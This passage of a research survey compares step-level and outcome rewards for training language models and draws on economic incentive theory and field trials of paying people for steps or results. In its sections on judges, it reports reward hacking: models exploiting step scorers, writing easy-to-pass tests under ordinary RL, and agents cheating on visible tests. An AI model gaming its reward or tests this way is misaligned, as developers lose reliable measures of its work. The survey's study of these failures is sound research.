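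*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves a general version of this result. It also proves that, if the data cover the relevant behaviour well enough, learning from outcome data is not fundamentally harder, statistically, than learning from step data. The number of samples needed grows by at most a polynomial factor in the number of steps.

The theorem rules out an exponential gap between the two kinds of data, but a polynomial gap can still be large. If the factor were the square of the number of steps, a 100-step task could need 10,000 times as many samples. Step scores could therefore still greatly reduce the number of samples needed in practice.

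*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) offers another way to get step rewards from outcome data alone. Its method rewards the model for reaching states that successful attempts tend to visit. Here too, the best policy under the step rewards is also best under the original outcome reward.

### Training on step scores

Two recent comparisons favour step scoring in training, but each changes more than where credit goes. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K using GRPO. They varied how much of the reward came from the steps and how much from the final answer. A program scored the steps by comparing their calculations with those in a reference solution. A language model helped examine errors on a set of 45 questions, and the researchers also reported how many traces on that set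 were logically valid.

| Share of reward from steps | Correct answers | Valid traces on 45 questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 40% |
| 10% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% | 61.1% | 60% |
| 100% | 63.7% | 22% |

Rewarding only the steps gave the most correct answers but the fewest valid traces. According to the abstract, this condition had higher validity, which contradicts the paper's results. These traces also differed most in length from the reference solutions, and some repeated steps. Basing a tenth of the reward on the final answer gave much better reasoning and slightly less accurate answers, although with only 45 questions these measurements are rough.

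The step reward in this experiment was the share of steps that matched the reference. GRPO still spread credit evenly over the whole response. The gain in accuracy therefore came from a more informative score, not from more precise credit. With partial marks, for example, GRPO can learn from a group of responses whose final answers are all wrong.

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) also used one score per response in *ScalePRM*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, using a judge that examined the steps before accepting or rejecting the whole solution. The trained model averaged 47.4 percent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 percent when a program checked the final answers. The average was 44.1 percent with a judge that marked the steps without explaining why, so most of the gain depended on the written explanations.

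The judge in this experiment had 14 billion parameters and was trained on the verdicts of a 32-billion-parameter model. Some of the gain may have come from information from these larger models that checking the final answer would not provide.

Step rewards can also protect abilities that outcome rewards weaken. In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), training on final answers alone made a model worse at abductive reasoning (inferring an explanation from observations) than it was before training. Basing a fifth of the reward on how well the steps matched a reference trace restored the ability. Rewarding causally important reasoning, which improved traces in the experiments on 40 tasks, is another way to combine step and outcome rewards, and it does not require a judge to decide whether each step is correct.

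DeepSeek tried step-scoring models while developing R1 and left them out. It gave three reasons: general reasoning has no clear division into steps, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and models learn to exploit a learned scorer, which then needs retraining. DeepSeek found such scorers useful for ranking finished answers and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training.

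DeepSeek later rewarded sound reasoning without dividing it into steps, so credit still went to the proof as a whole. For *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), it trained a verifier to find faults in a complete proof and grade it 0, 0.5 or 1. Another check tested whether the reported faults were real. The model writing the proofs received a reward for its grade and for assessing its own work accurately. This model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

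### Agents

Agents' work divides more naturally into steps, because each action produces a new observation. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of assigning credit on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. None of them uses a step judge. The paper's method gives credit to a single step by finding points in different attempts where the agent saw the same thing, then comparing how the attempts went from there. This works like a restart from an intermediate state, but uses attempts the agent has already made.

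| Credit for each step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Result of the whole attempt | 85.9% |
| Comparison from the same observation | 84.6% |
| Equal mix of the two | 93.1% |
| Mix that varies by step | 96.9% |
| Same varying weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

The varying mix gave more weight to the step comparison when the agent's response was less probable than usual for that attempt. Shuffling the weights removed most of the benefit, so it mattered which steps received which weights. Neither source of credit was clearly better on its own. The step comparison assigns credit more precisely, but it is often based on few attempts and can group situations with different histories.

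Each result comes from one training run, using the checkpoint that did best in the evaluations. The final checkpoint for the varying mix did almost as well, at 96.1 percent.

*Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) uses a step-scoring model to train agents for data analysis. The resulting agent scored 78.7 percent on DABench and 64.8 percent on TableBench, beating one trained only on outcomes. After 200 updates, the outcome-trained agent had lost more of the variety in its responses and its reward had stopped rising. Random drift could explain the loss of variety, but so could other causes.

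Developers can also penalize particular actions without judging every step. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi, describes training several specialist versions of a 375-billion-parameter model with a variant of GRPO. Each attempt got a score for its result, and three of the specialists also lost points for malformed, invented or repeated tool calls.

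The specialist in office tasks quickly learned to avoid these penalties. The share of attempts with a malformed or invented call fell from 32.2 to 0.1 percent, with almost all of the drop in the first 30 updates. The agent's score after penalties rose by 21.3 points, from 58.9 to 80.2, but its score for the tasks themselves rose by only 11.0, from 69.3 to 80.3. About half of the 21.3-point gain therefore came from avoiding penalties. Without a comparison run that had no penalties, it is unclear whether cleaner tool use also helped the agent complete more tasks.

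The search specialist's gain is less certain. The developers left out attempts that exceeded the length limit and found that its task score rose from 55.4 to 61.8 percent. If those attempts are counted as failures, the score rose only from 47.6 to 47.9 percent.

### Judges that misplace errors

A step score can improve credit only if the judge finds the right step. Yeadon and colleagues gave eight language models the physics solutions and asked them to name the first error. For the 107 solutions that contained one, the results were as follows:

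| Verdict | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right step | 26% | 38% |
| Too early | 15% | 11% |
| Too late | 21% | 35% |
| No error found | 38% | 17% |

If training rewarded every step before the first one the judge rejected, it would reward the actual first error whenever the judge rejected only a later step or found no error. That would happen in 59 percent of the flawed solutions when the judge was not given the correct answer, and in 51 percent when it was.

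These averages include some weak judges. The strongest, Claude Fable 5, flagged 73 percent of the flawed solutions without seeing the answer, and only 4 percent of the sound ones. People also find it hard to identify the exact step that contains an error. In a pilot study, six annotators agreed on the step only 43 percent of the time, although they usually agreed on whether a solution contained an error.

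Giving the judges the correct answer raised the share of wrong-answer solutions they flagged by 30 percentage points. It brought no improvement on solutions with a correct answer but an error in the reasoning, which is where step supervision is supposed to help most. When the researchers falsely told seven of the judges that a wrong answer was correct, those judges flagged the solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer.

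Rahman and colleagues found a similar bias in labels for training judges. Their labelling model tended to accept flawed steps when the final answer was right and to reject sound steps when the answer was wrong. They got a slightly better judge from labels made without the answer, by majority vote over 16 independent checks of each step.

Errors also spread from one step to the next. A wrong assumption may look reasonable until a later line contradicts it, and a judge reading in order will then reject the later line. In *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask whether the earlier text supports a step and whether that step supports what follows. They treat the point where an error becomes visible as only a clue to its origin.

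Most tests of judges use mathematics and require only a verdict on the whole solution. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban, with errors that experts have marked or checked. Researchers can use these to test whether a judge that rejects a solution has found the real flaw.

### Models that exploit the judge

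A judge that only chooses among finished answers sees text the model would write anyway, whereas training on the judge's scores pushes the model to find text that the judge overrates. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems, using only the scores from a judge that scores each step. The scores rose above 0.9 out of 1 while accuracy stayed below 4 percent. A model this small would solve few of these problems anyway, but the near-perfect scores show that the judge was a poor measure of correctness. Changes in style accounted for about 43 percent of the increase in scores.

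The two families of judges in this study had different weaknesses. The Skywork judges encouraged elaborate but flawed reasoning. The judges from Alibaba's Qwen team encouraged short text with too little content to be wrong, and they often still gave a solution a high score when the researchers paired it with a different question.

The way an algorithm combines step scores can also reward a model for adding easy steps. Suppose a judge gives 0.9 to each sound step and 0.1 to a wrong one. A solution with four sound steps and one wrong step has a total of 3.7 and an average of 0.74. Adding five easy, correct steps raises the total to 8.2 and the average to 0.82, although the mistake is still there. The lowest score stays at 0.1, which is why *Stop Summation* (2025) recommends using it.

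In that paper's experiments, adding up the scores taught a model to write more thinking steps and fewer steps towards a solution. When the reward penalized responses with many steps, the model learned to put everything into one very long step. In a third case, it wrote only irrelevant replies such as "Happy Birthday." The judge scored each step without information about whether more would follow, and it did not mark these replies as wrong. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports both empty responses and single, very long steps in its training runs.

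Agents can also exploit step scores. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the step score kept rising during training while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The agent's behaviour had moved too far from the behaviour used to train the model that scored the steps.

Giving partial credit to failed responses carries a similar risk, because a response can earn step bonuses for fluent reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts the average bonus among the wrong answers to a prompt from each wrong answer's bonus. Step scores can then rank the wrong answers against each other, but they can't raise the average reward for wrong answers.

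Training a model against a judge that scores its reasoning text can also make that text less informative, because the model may learn to leave out whatever the judge penalizes.

### Labels that favour expected methods

A step judge may also penalize sound reasoning that differs from the method it expects. Palandye and colleagues gave no credit for a correct calculation if it was missing from the reference solution, so a model could lose reward for finding a shorter solution.

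Expert labels can have the same bias. In one problem from the study by Ren and colleagues, a model had to find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It estimated their size from the number's sixth root, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it replaces the intended derivation. But a whole number has only one prime factorization, so the match proves the answer. The label is reasonable for a test of number theory, but using it as a training reward would discourage a valid method.

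The problem is likely to grow as models find methods that their judges don't know. Checking results leaves models free to use such methods, as long as the check is reliable.

### Approval without credit for later results

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) introduced myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, a method that changes which rewards a step can receive. An overseer (a person or a trusted model) scores each action by how useful it seems for the future. Training then uses only that action's immediate reward and gives it no credit for anything that happens later.

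In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewarded the tests when the code later passed, so the model learned to write tests that were easy to pass. Under MONA, the tests were rewarded based on an overseer's approval of the tests themselves, and their effect on the later reward did not count. This prevented the model from learning to write easy tests to gain reward, without the overseer having to detect that strategy.

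Scoring each step gives this protection only if later step scores don't count toward an earlier action's credit. Otherwise, training can still reward the model for influencing the judge or making later steps easier to approve. Uesato and colleagues had made a similar argument about user preferences. An assistant trained on overall satisfaction may learn to change what users want, but one that gets credit only for the approval of each individual action is not rewarded for this. When they trained on step scores, they treated every step as a separate episode, which also cut off credit from later steps.

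MONA can't prevent a model from deceiving the overseer within a single action. It also limits what the model can learn, because a useful move gets no extra reward if the overseer doesn't recognize its value. In the Game of 24, an overseer who judged moves only by whether the arithmetic was correct would approve 4 − 3 = 1, and the model would never learn from the failure that followed.

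## Economic theory of pay for outcomes and how far it fits a trained model

Employers face a similar choice between paying people for results and supervising how they work. Since the 1970s, economists have studied this choice with models in which an employer (usually called the principal) sets a rule for pay and a worker (the agent) decides how to respond. The worker dislikes effort and the employer can't see it, so pay has to depend on something the employer can observe, such as sales, which are also affected by luck.

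Scoring a language model on its final answer resembles paying a worker for results, and several of the economists' conclusions carry over to training. But the employer and the developer lack different information. In most of the economic models, the employer knows how effort affects results but not how hard the worker tried. A developer can read every token the language model wrote but doesn't know which tokens affected the score.

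### Which signals pay should depend on

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when an employer who already pays for a result x should also use a second signal y. Let p(x, y; a) be the probability of seeing x and y together when the worker's effort is a. The second signal has no value if this probability splits into two factors, only one of which depends on effort:

$$p(x,y;a)=k(x,y)\,h(x;a)$$

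In that case, y adds no information about effort beyond what x provides. Otherwise, some pay rule that uses y makes both sides better off, however noisy y is, provided y is free to collect and use. A very small bonus tied to y improves the incentive to work while adding almost no risk to the worker's income.

Holmström's example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also fail because of a part he doesn't control. If the employer can find out what caused the failure, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when that part was the cause.

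Extra information can be useless, as an insurance example in Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), shows. Suppose a customer's precautions affect the chance of a burglary but not the size of the loss. Once a burglary has happened, the size of the loss is no evidence of how careful the customer was. Under the best policy, the customer therefore pays a fixed amount per burglary and the insurer covers the rest.

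Economists have used the informativeness principle to criticize executive pay. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, several researchers have tested whether pay is efficient by looking for informative signals that contracts leave out. One such signal is the performance of similar firms, which helps separate an executive's work from general economic conditions. In his lecture, Holmström supports such comparisons in many cases but warns that they can distort decisions. For example, removing the whole effect of oil prices from an oil executive's pay would distort investment.

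GRPO makes a comparable adjustment when it subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score. A hard problem lowers every attempt's score, and the subtraction removes that shared effect. Comparing workers with each other makes their pay less risky, but it can also discourage cooperation or encourage collusion. Attempts sampled separately normally can't help or collude with each other, so the adjustment is safer in training.

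A step score is also an additional signal, but the principle doesn't guarantee that adding one improves training, partly because the proof is for an employer who can choose any pay rule. Holmström notes that an informative signal may not help if the employer can use only a limited class of rules. Training recipes often add a step score to the final score with a fixed weight, which is a very limited class of rules.

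The principle also concerns a worker who chooses only how hard to work and can't separately manipulate the signal. But a model can learn to write text that a step judge overrates, so scores that were informative about its earlier text may be a poor guide to its text after training.

### One result from many contributors

A team often produces a single result, and nobody outside can tell who contributed what. Holmström's *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) examines whether any way of sharing the proceeds can make everyone work as hard as they should. Border's *Moral hazard in teams* (2004), a set of lecture notes on Holmström's paper, gives a short argument that no way of sharing can do this if the team divides exactly what it produces.

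The best total outcome requires each member to work until another unit of effort costs as much as it adds to the output. Members will do this only if they each gain a full dollar from every extra dollar of output. But the team must divide that dollar among its members, so their gains can add up to only one dollar. With two or more members, the two conditions can't both hold. This argument covers only smooth sharing rules, but Border also gives a longer proof for rules with sudden jumps.

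Suppose two people produce an output equal to the sum of their efforts, and effort a costs each of them a²/2. The surplus, output minus total cost, is largest when each chooses an effort of 1, which gives an output of 2, a total cost of 1 and a surplus of 1. If they split the output equally, each receives only half of what an extra unit of their own effort produces, so each chooses an effort of 0.5. Output falls to 1 and the surplus to 0.75.

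The remedy is to let the team receive less than it produces. For example, each member could get 0.8 if output reaches 2 and nothing otherwise. An effort of 1 costs 0.5, so it is worthwhile if the other member also makes it, and a member who slacks off loses the whole payment. The remaining 0.4 goes to someone outside the team. The arrangement is fragile because neither member would work if each expected the other not to. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that the remedy doesn't generally work when team members dislike risk.

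GRPO resembles the remedy because it gives every token in a response the full advantage instead of a share. A score is only a number in a calculation, so a developer can apply all of it to each of 10,000 tokens and doesn't face the team's problem of having too little reward to give every member the full amount.

Even splitting the reward equally would do less harm in training than in a team. If every response had 1,000 tokens and each token got a thousandth of the advantage, the update would point in the same direction but be a thousand times smaller. A higher learning rate, the setting that determines how far each update moves the weights, would correct this. A worker whose reward is halved works less because the work takes as much effort as before. The closest equivalent in training is a penalty for departing from the original model, which makes the final model depend on the size of the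 reward. When responses differ in length, dividing the advantage by length also causes the length bias in the original GRPO.

Giving every token the full score doesn't show which tokens contributed to it. Each token's update still depends on how all the other tokens turned out, so updates get noisier as responses get longer. Holmström's remedy works without identifying each team member's contribution because the members already know what they did and how much effort it took.

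### Several tasks, unequally measured

Many jobs include some work that is easy to measure and some that isn't. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, use the dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores as an example. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills on the test. Holmström and Milgrom show that a fixed salary, which the opponents preferred, can be the best contract even when some of the work can be measured well and objectively.

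The reason is that workers have to divide their attention between tasks. Suppose a worker produces goods whose quantity the employer can count exactly but whose quality is hard to judge. If the worker cares only about the total amount of effort, they will put all of it into whichever task pays more per unit of effort. Where quality is essential, the employer therefore has to reward effort on both equally. If quality can't be measured at all, the best bonus for quantity is zero. The worker may still do some of both, because people often put in some effort without a bonus.

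The theory correctly predicts that unmeasured qualities are at risk, but they decline in training for different reasons. A worker in this theory takes effort away from a quality that doesn't affect pay, whereas a model doesn't tire or divide its working day between tasks. When a quality has no effect on the score, the policy gradient on average doesn't push the model toward or away from it. An unrewarded quality can still decline if dropping it raises the score, if a length limit makes it compete with something useful, or through drift and shared weights.

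Some remedies also apply to model training. Employers can weaken the bonus when a measure is poor, and developers can train for less time on a scorer they don't trust, as DeepSeek did with its preference-based scores. Employers can also give the tasks that are easy to measure to one person and the rest to another. The nearest equivalent for developers is to train separate specialist models, since tasks learned by a single network share its weights.

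Employers can also use rules in place of bonuses. In his lecture, Holmström considers a worker who could do the job equally well at home but would have other things to do there. The less the employer pays for results, the more reason it has to restrict those other activities. Developers can similarly block access to a test's answer files instead of trying to penalize every attempt to read them. This prevents one form of cheating even if the scorer cannot detect it.

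### Distortion and noise in one formula

In papers from 1992 and 2002, the economist George Baker developed a model that separates two faults in a performance measure. Noise is random variation the worker doesn't control. Distortion is a systematic gap between what the measure rewards and what the employer values.

In a simple version, the worker has two tasks and puts effort a₁ into the first and a₂ into the second. Effort a = (a₁, a₂) costs the worker |a|²/2, where |a|² = a₁² + a₂². The employer gets a value of f·a = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂. The measure is g·a plus noise with variance s². The employer pays a salary plus a bonus of b times the measure, and the worker's aversion to risk is r.

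The worker gains b g·a from the bonus on average, minus the cost of effort. The best choice is a = b g, so the worker follows the measure's priorities g, whatever the employer's priorities f may be. With normally distributed noise and the usual assumption about risk aversion, the worker needs extra pay of r b² s²/2 to accept the uncertain income. The total surplus for both sides is the value of the work minus the cost of effort and this payment:

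$$S(b)=b\,f\cdot g-\frac{b^2}{2}\left(|g|^2+r s^2\right)$$

Setting the slope to zero gives the best bonus rate and the surplus it produces:

$$b^*=\frac{f\cdot g}{|g|^2+r s^2},\qquad S(b^*)=\frac{(f\cdot g)^2}{2\left(|g|^2+r s^2\right)}$$

Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, get the same formula for the last period of a longer relationship. If the employer could observe effort directly, the surplus would be |f|²/2. The following examples show what different measures achieve:

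| Value f | Measure g | Risk term r s² | Best bonus rate | Surplus | Surplus if effort were visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the top row, the measure does not cover the second task. The worker does the first task perfectly and the second not at all, which loses half the possible surplus even without noise. With a risk term of 1, the employer halves the bonus and the surplus halves again.

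In the bottom row, the second activity raises the measure but is worthless to the employer, like opening accounts that customers never asked for. Half of the bonus pays for this activity. A bonus rate of 1 would reduce the surplus from 0.25 to zero, because the useful work would be worth 0.5 more than the effort it took, but the effort spent on manipulation would cost 0.5. If the manipulation did harm, with f = (1, −2), then f·g would be negative and any positive bonus would be worse than none.

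Without a risk cost, a measure can achieve a share cos²θ of the possible surplus, where θ is the angle between f and g. A measure at 45 degrees to the employer's priorities achieves half, as in the top row, and one at 90 degrees achieves none.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, uses Baker's analysis to argue that a performance measure should be judged by whether it leads people to do valuable things. A common mistake is to judge it by how closely it correlates with what the employer values. A division's earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, but paying managers for earnings can still lead them to neglect the long term.

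The same mistake is possible with reward models. A reward model's scores may correlate well with human judgments across many responses partly because responses to easy problems are usually better. That part of the correlation doesn't show how well the reward model would compare two responses to the same problem. Even good agreement on existing responses doesn't show what a language model would learn to write if training rewarded high scores.

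Gibbons concludes that "alignment is more important than noise", but his version of the model leaves out risk aversion, so noise doesn't reduce the surplus. The conclusion can fail for a worker who dislikes risk. In the table, with a risk term of 3, the perfectly aligned measure gives a surplus of 0.4, less than the 0.5 from a distorted measure without noise. The conclusion still fits a trained model well.

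### Noise without a dislike of risk

A developer doesn't have to pay a model for accepting an uncertain score, so the risk term drops out of the formula. Noise instead makes the updates less accurate. To see the effect, let a now stand for how far training has moved a model's behaviour from its starting point. Suppose each update follows the score but also includes a penalty that pulls the behaviour back:

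$$a_{\text{new}}=a+\eta\,(b\,g-a+\text{error})$$

Here η is the learning rate and b is the weight of the reward relative to the penalty. The error averages zero and, for each component of a, has variance σ²/N when the update uses N attempts. After many updates, the average behaviour is b g, which is exactly what the worker would choose. Each component varies around that average with variance

$$\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{(2-\eta)\,N}$$

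With a learning rate of 0.1 and σ² = 1, this variance is 0.053 with one attempt per update and 0.003 with 16. Enough attempts per update make the variance negligible, but the distortion remains because they do not move the average from b g towards what the developer values.

A lower learning rate also reduces the variation, but training then needs more updates, so noise can increase the computation required even though it doesn't change the target. Without the penalty, nothing corrects changes in behaviour that don't affect the score, so the errors accumulate as random drift.

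An employer can also average over more results, but only as fast as the worker produces them, whereas a developer can often sample thousands of attempts at the same problems. When attempts are slow or expensive, as with agents that work for hours, noise is again a serious limit.

Misattributed credit can act as noise or as distortion. When GRPO raises the probability of an irrelevant aside in one response and lowers it in another, the changes act as noise and average out. A critic that consistently overestimates the value of the aside causes distortion if lambda is below 1, which would change g in the formula. Clipping and division by response length can also change g. The training algorithm can therefore introduce distortion even if the checker scores every answer correctly.

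### Why employers pay for results when results are uncertain

Baker's formula and the simpler one for a single task both give a smaller bonus when the result is riskier. Prendergast (2002), in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives*, found little support for this in earlier research. Of 11 studies of executives and other employees paid in shares or options, three found weaker incentives where risk was higher, three found stronger ones and five found no clear relationship. All three studies of sharecropping found that sharecroppers kept a larger part of the crop where returns were more uncertain. Three of five studies of franchising found that firms used it more in riskier settings, and the other two found no clear relationship.

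Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty also affects whether an employer knows what the worker should do. He describes a construction firm with projects in Canada and Armenia. The firm knows how to do business in Canada, so it makes most decisions itself, watches how the manager works and pays mainly a salary. It knows much less about Armenia, so it leaves decisions to the local manager and ties pay to the project's profit.

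His model has a worker who can do one of several tasks. The return on each task varies with standard deviation σ, and the worker knows the returns but the employer doesn't. Checking output costs more than checking effort, by an amount m. The worker also gets a small private benefit B from one of the tasks. If the employer pays for effort, the worker picks the task with the private benefit. If the employer pays for output, the worker picks the most profitable one. With two tasks that look equally good to the employer and have normally distributed returns, paying for output is better when

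$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\pi}}>m+\frac{B}{2}$$

The left side is the average gain from choosing the better task. If m is 0.5 and B is 0.1, output pay is better when σ exceeds 0.97. With three tasks, the threshold falls to 0.67, because the worker's knowledge is more valuable when there are more options. The usual reason for weakening the bonus is that workers dislike risk, but everyone in this model is indifferent to it. Prendergast accepts that risk aversion can still matter in practice.

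This gives developers a reason to score results when they don't know the best method, since a step judge might penalize that method. It also gives them a reason to penalize steps they know are bad, such as the malformed tool calls in K2-Horizon's training. The case for outcome scoring is stronger in model training than in Prendergast's example because a program can often check an answer more cheaply than people or large models can check every step.

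The comparison is limited because the manager in Armenia already knows which decisions are likely to succeed, while a model that hasn't learned the best method has to find it by trial and error. It may fail, as many models did in the puzzle games.

Prendergast's conclusion also depends on a good measure of output. If accounts are easier to falsify in Armenia than in Canada, paying for profit becomes less attractive where the firm knows least, and the usual link between risk and weaker bonuses can return. Developers face this problem on open-ended tasks, where they may not know which steps are best or have a reliable way to judge the result.

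### A worker responds to a contract, but training changes the model

These economic models assume that workers know what they did and understand how it affects their pay. An employee who wins a sale after telling an irrelevant story is paid for the sale, but can still judge whether the story helped. In training, the algorithm's weight updates determine what the model learns from a reward, and the model can't exclude a useless sentence from them. This is why the economic theory covers bad measures extensively but barely addresses misattributed credit.

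Incentives also affect a model for longer than they affect a worker in the simplest theory, who stops chasing a bonus when the employer abolishes it. A model keeps what it learned after training ends. Removing the reward only stops further reinforcement, so the developer may need additional training to reverse what the model learned.

A worker can exploit a bad contract as soon as it is announced, while a model that learns only from rewards must first find the exploit by chance. This difference shrinks when a model can reason about its grader. Many of Vaid's agents cheated as soon as they learned that passing the visible tests was enough, and the late o3 checkpoint was much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. Such models respond to expected rewards much as the theory's workers do, so changing what they believe about the grader can change their behaviour even if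 the reward stays the same.

Workers also respond to rewards outside the contract. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test even without a bonus, because good results suggest talent and can lead to a raise later. Something similar can happen in training, even if the model has no foresight. If a developer keeps a benchmark out of the reward but uses it to choose which version to release, versions that score well still have an advantage, including any that do so by exploiting the benchmark's flaws.

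In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2019), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield apply the economic theory of incomplete contracts to AI. Like an employment contract, a reward function can't cover every situation. They compare a person and a robot whose only stated goal is to carry boxes across a room. If a vase is in the way, the person walks around it, because law and custom fill the gaps in the contract. The robot has no such guidance and may knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need a way to learn and apply these unwritten terms.

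Today's language models have learned many of these norms from human writing, so they start with more guidance than the robot. But a model that knows a norm may still break it when doing so raises the score. Workers who break such norms may face dismissal, prosecution or their colleagues' disapproval, even if the bonus formula omits the norm. In training, a norm constrains the model to a similar degree only if breaking it lowers the score, or if the model's existing inclination to follow it remains after the updates.

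## Field evidence on paying people for outcomes

Paying for results can raise output a great deal. In a study published in 2000, the economist Edward Lazear examined Safelite, an American windscreen repair firm, as it switched its installers from hourly wages to a payment for each windscreen. Output per worker rose by 44 percent, and profits also rose. About half of the increase in output came from individual installers working faster, which is the only part that resembles training a single model. The rest came mainly from changes in the workforce, because piece rates helped the firm attract and keep fast installers.

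The job suited this kind of pay because one person fits each windscreen, the firm can count the windscreens fitted, and installers already know how to do the work. Speed could have lowered quality, but installers had to redo their own faulty work unpaid. Medicine and teaching have fewer of these advantages, and some trials in those fields have also tested paying for the steps toward an outcome.

### Paying for steps or for results

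In *Different Strokes for Different Folks*, Mohanan, Donato and colleagues (2019) compared the two kinds of pay in maternity care. They worked with private providers in rural Karnataka, an Indian state, from 2012 to 2014 and assigned them to three groups at random. The final analysis covered 135 providers:

- 53 could earn bonuses for low rates of heavy bleeding after birth, pre-eclampsia (a blood pressure disorder of pregnancy), sepsis and newborn death.
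- 38 could earn bonuses for following World Health Organization guidelines, from care in pregnancy to advice about the newborn.
- 44 got the same guidelines but no bonus.

Both contracts had a maximum bonus of about $2,700, slightly more than 15 percent of a specialist doctor's salary. The researchers measured performance by interviewing 2,895 mothers instead of relying on the providers' records.

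Heavy bleeding affected 36.5 percent of mothers in the group without bonuses. The rate was 8.4 percentage points lower when providers earned bonuses for steps and 7.4 points lower when they earned bonuses for results, so the two contracts worked about equally well. Providers in both bonus groups were more likely to stock drugs that limit bleeding. None of the other three outcomes clearly improved, but providers had less control over them. Pre-eclampsia, for example, develops during pregnancy, and doctors can do little to prevent it.

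The bonuses for results cost about four times as much, an average of $1,033 per provider compared with $252. This ratio applies only to these contracts. Mohanan and colleagues chose the rates to fit a budget and tested only one set of rates for each contract, so smaller bonuses for results might have worked just as well.

Providers with bonuses for results gave mothers less advice about newborn care, even though newborn survival was one of the results that earned a bonus. Many had said beforehand that newborn deaths were the hardest of the four outcomes to reduce, and they tended to attribute these deaths to what families did at home. They may have shifted their effort to work they expected to earn a bonus. Providers with bonuses for steps did not cut back, because giving the advice earned them money whether or not it worked.

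But those providers also became 7 percentage points more likely to massage the mother's abdomen after birth. Guidelines at the time included this step, but the World Health Organization stopped recommending it as standard practice in its 2012 revision. The providers with bonuses for results showed no significant change. Rewarding a list of steps can keep an outdated method in use, just as a step judge can give a language model more credit for using the expected method.

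A trial in Indian schools more clearly favoured rewarding steps. In *Incentives for Effort or Outputs?*, Hirshleifer (2021) studied 45 classes in Mumbai and Pune that used mathematics software. Pupils worked through interactive modules and then took a test. Some classes earned rewards for mastering the modules, some for their test results, and some received no rewards. All pupils then took a second, unrewarded test, so those rewarded for test results had no extra reason to try harder or cheat on it.

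On the second test, pupils rewarded for modules scored 0.58 standard deviations above those without rewards. That gain moves an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 72nd. Rewards for test results produced a gain of 0.24 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant in most versions of the analysis. Each gain of 0.1 standard deviations cost 32 cents per pupil with rewards for modules and 60 cents with rewards for test results.

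Pupils in this trial earned money for mastering modules. These were unusually good steps to reward because the software checked mastery and the modules taught what the test measured. Hirshleifer decided against paying for time because pupils could have stayed logged in while doing something else. Paying for mastery was therefore closer to rewarding a model for measured progress than to rewarding it for every line that contains no error.

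Impatience explains part of the difference. Before the trial, Hirshleifer measured which pupils gave extra weight to immediate rewards. Rewards for modules, which pupils could earn sooner and more often, worked better for these pupils than for others, by 0.28 standard deviations. A model in training has no such impatience, and at lambda = 1 the final score counts in full even for the first token, so this part of the benefit of rewarding modules should not carry over to step scoring.

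Results from American schools are less clear. *Financial Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fryer, 2011) reports trials with about 27,000 pupils in 203 schools, roughly half of which offered payments. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on separate, unrewarded tests.

| City and grade | What earned money | Average earned | Effect on reading | Effect on mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
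| Dallas, grade 2 | Reading a book and passing a quiz on it | $14 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| New York, grade 4 | Scores on ten tests | $139 | −0.03 | 0.06 |
| New York, grade 7 | Scores on ten tests | $232 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Chicago, grade 9 | Grades in five courses | $696 | −0.01 | −0.01 |

None of these effects is distinguishable from zero. The trials could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.15, so they may have missed small gains that would have been worth the cost. New York pupils did no better even on the tests they were paid for. On the last of these tests, seventh graders' mathematics scores were 0.12 lower than in the schools without payments.

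The Dallas average combined two groups with different results. Pupils who took their tests in English gained 0.17 in reading, while those who took them in Spanish scored 0.12 lower, though that drop could be due to chance. Fryer suspects that reading English books interfered with some pupils' progress in Spanish, but he had no definitive test of this.

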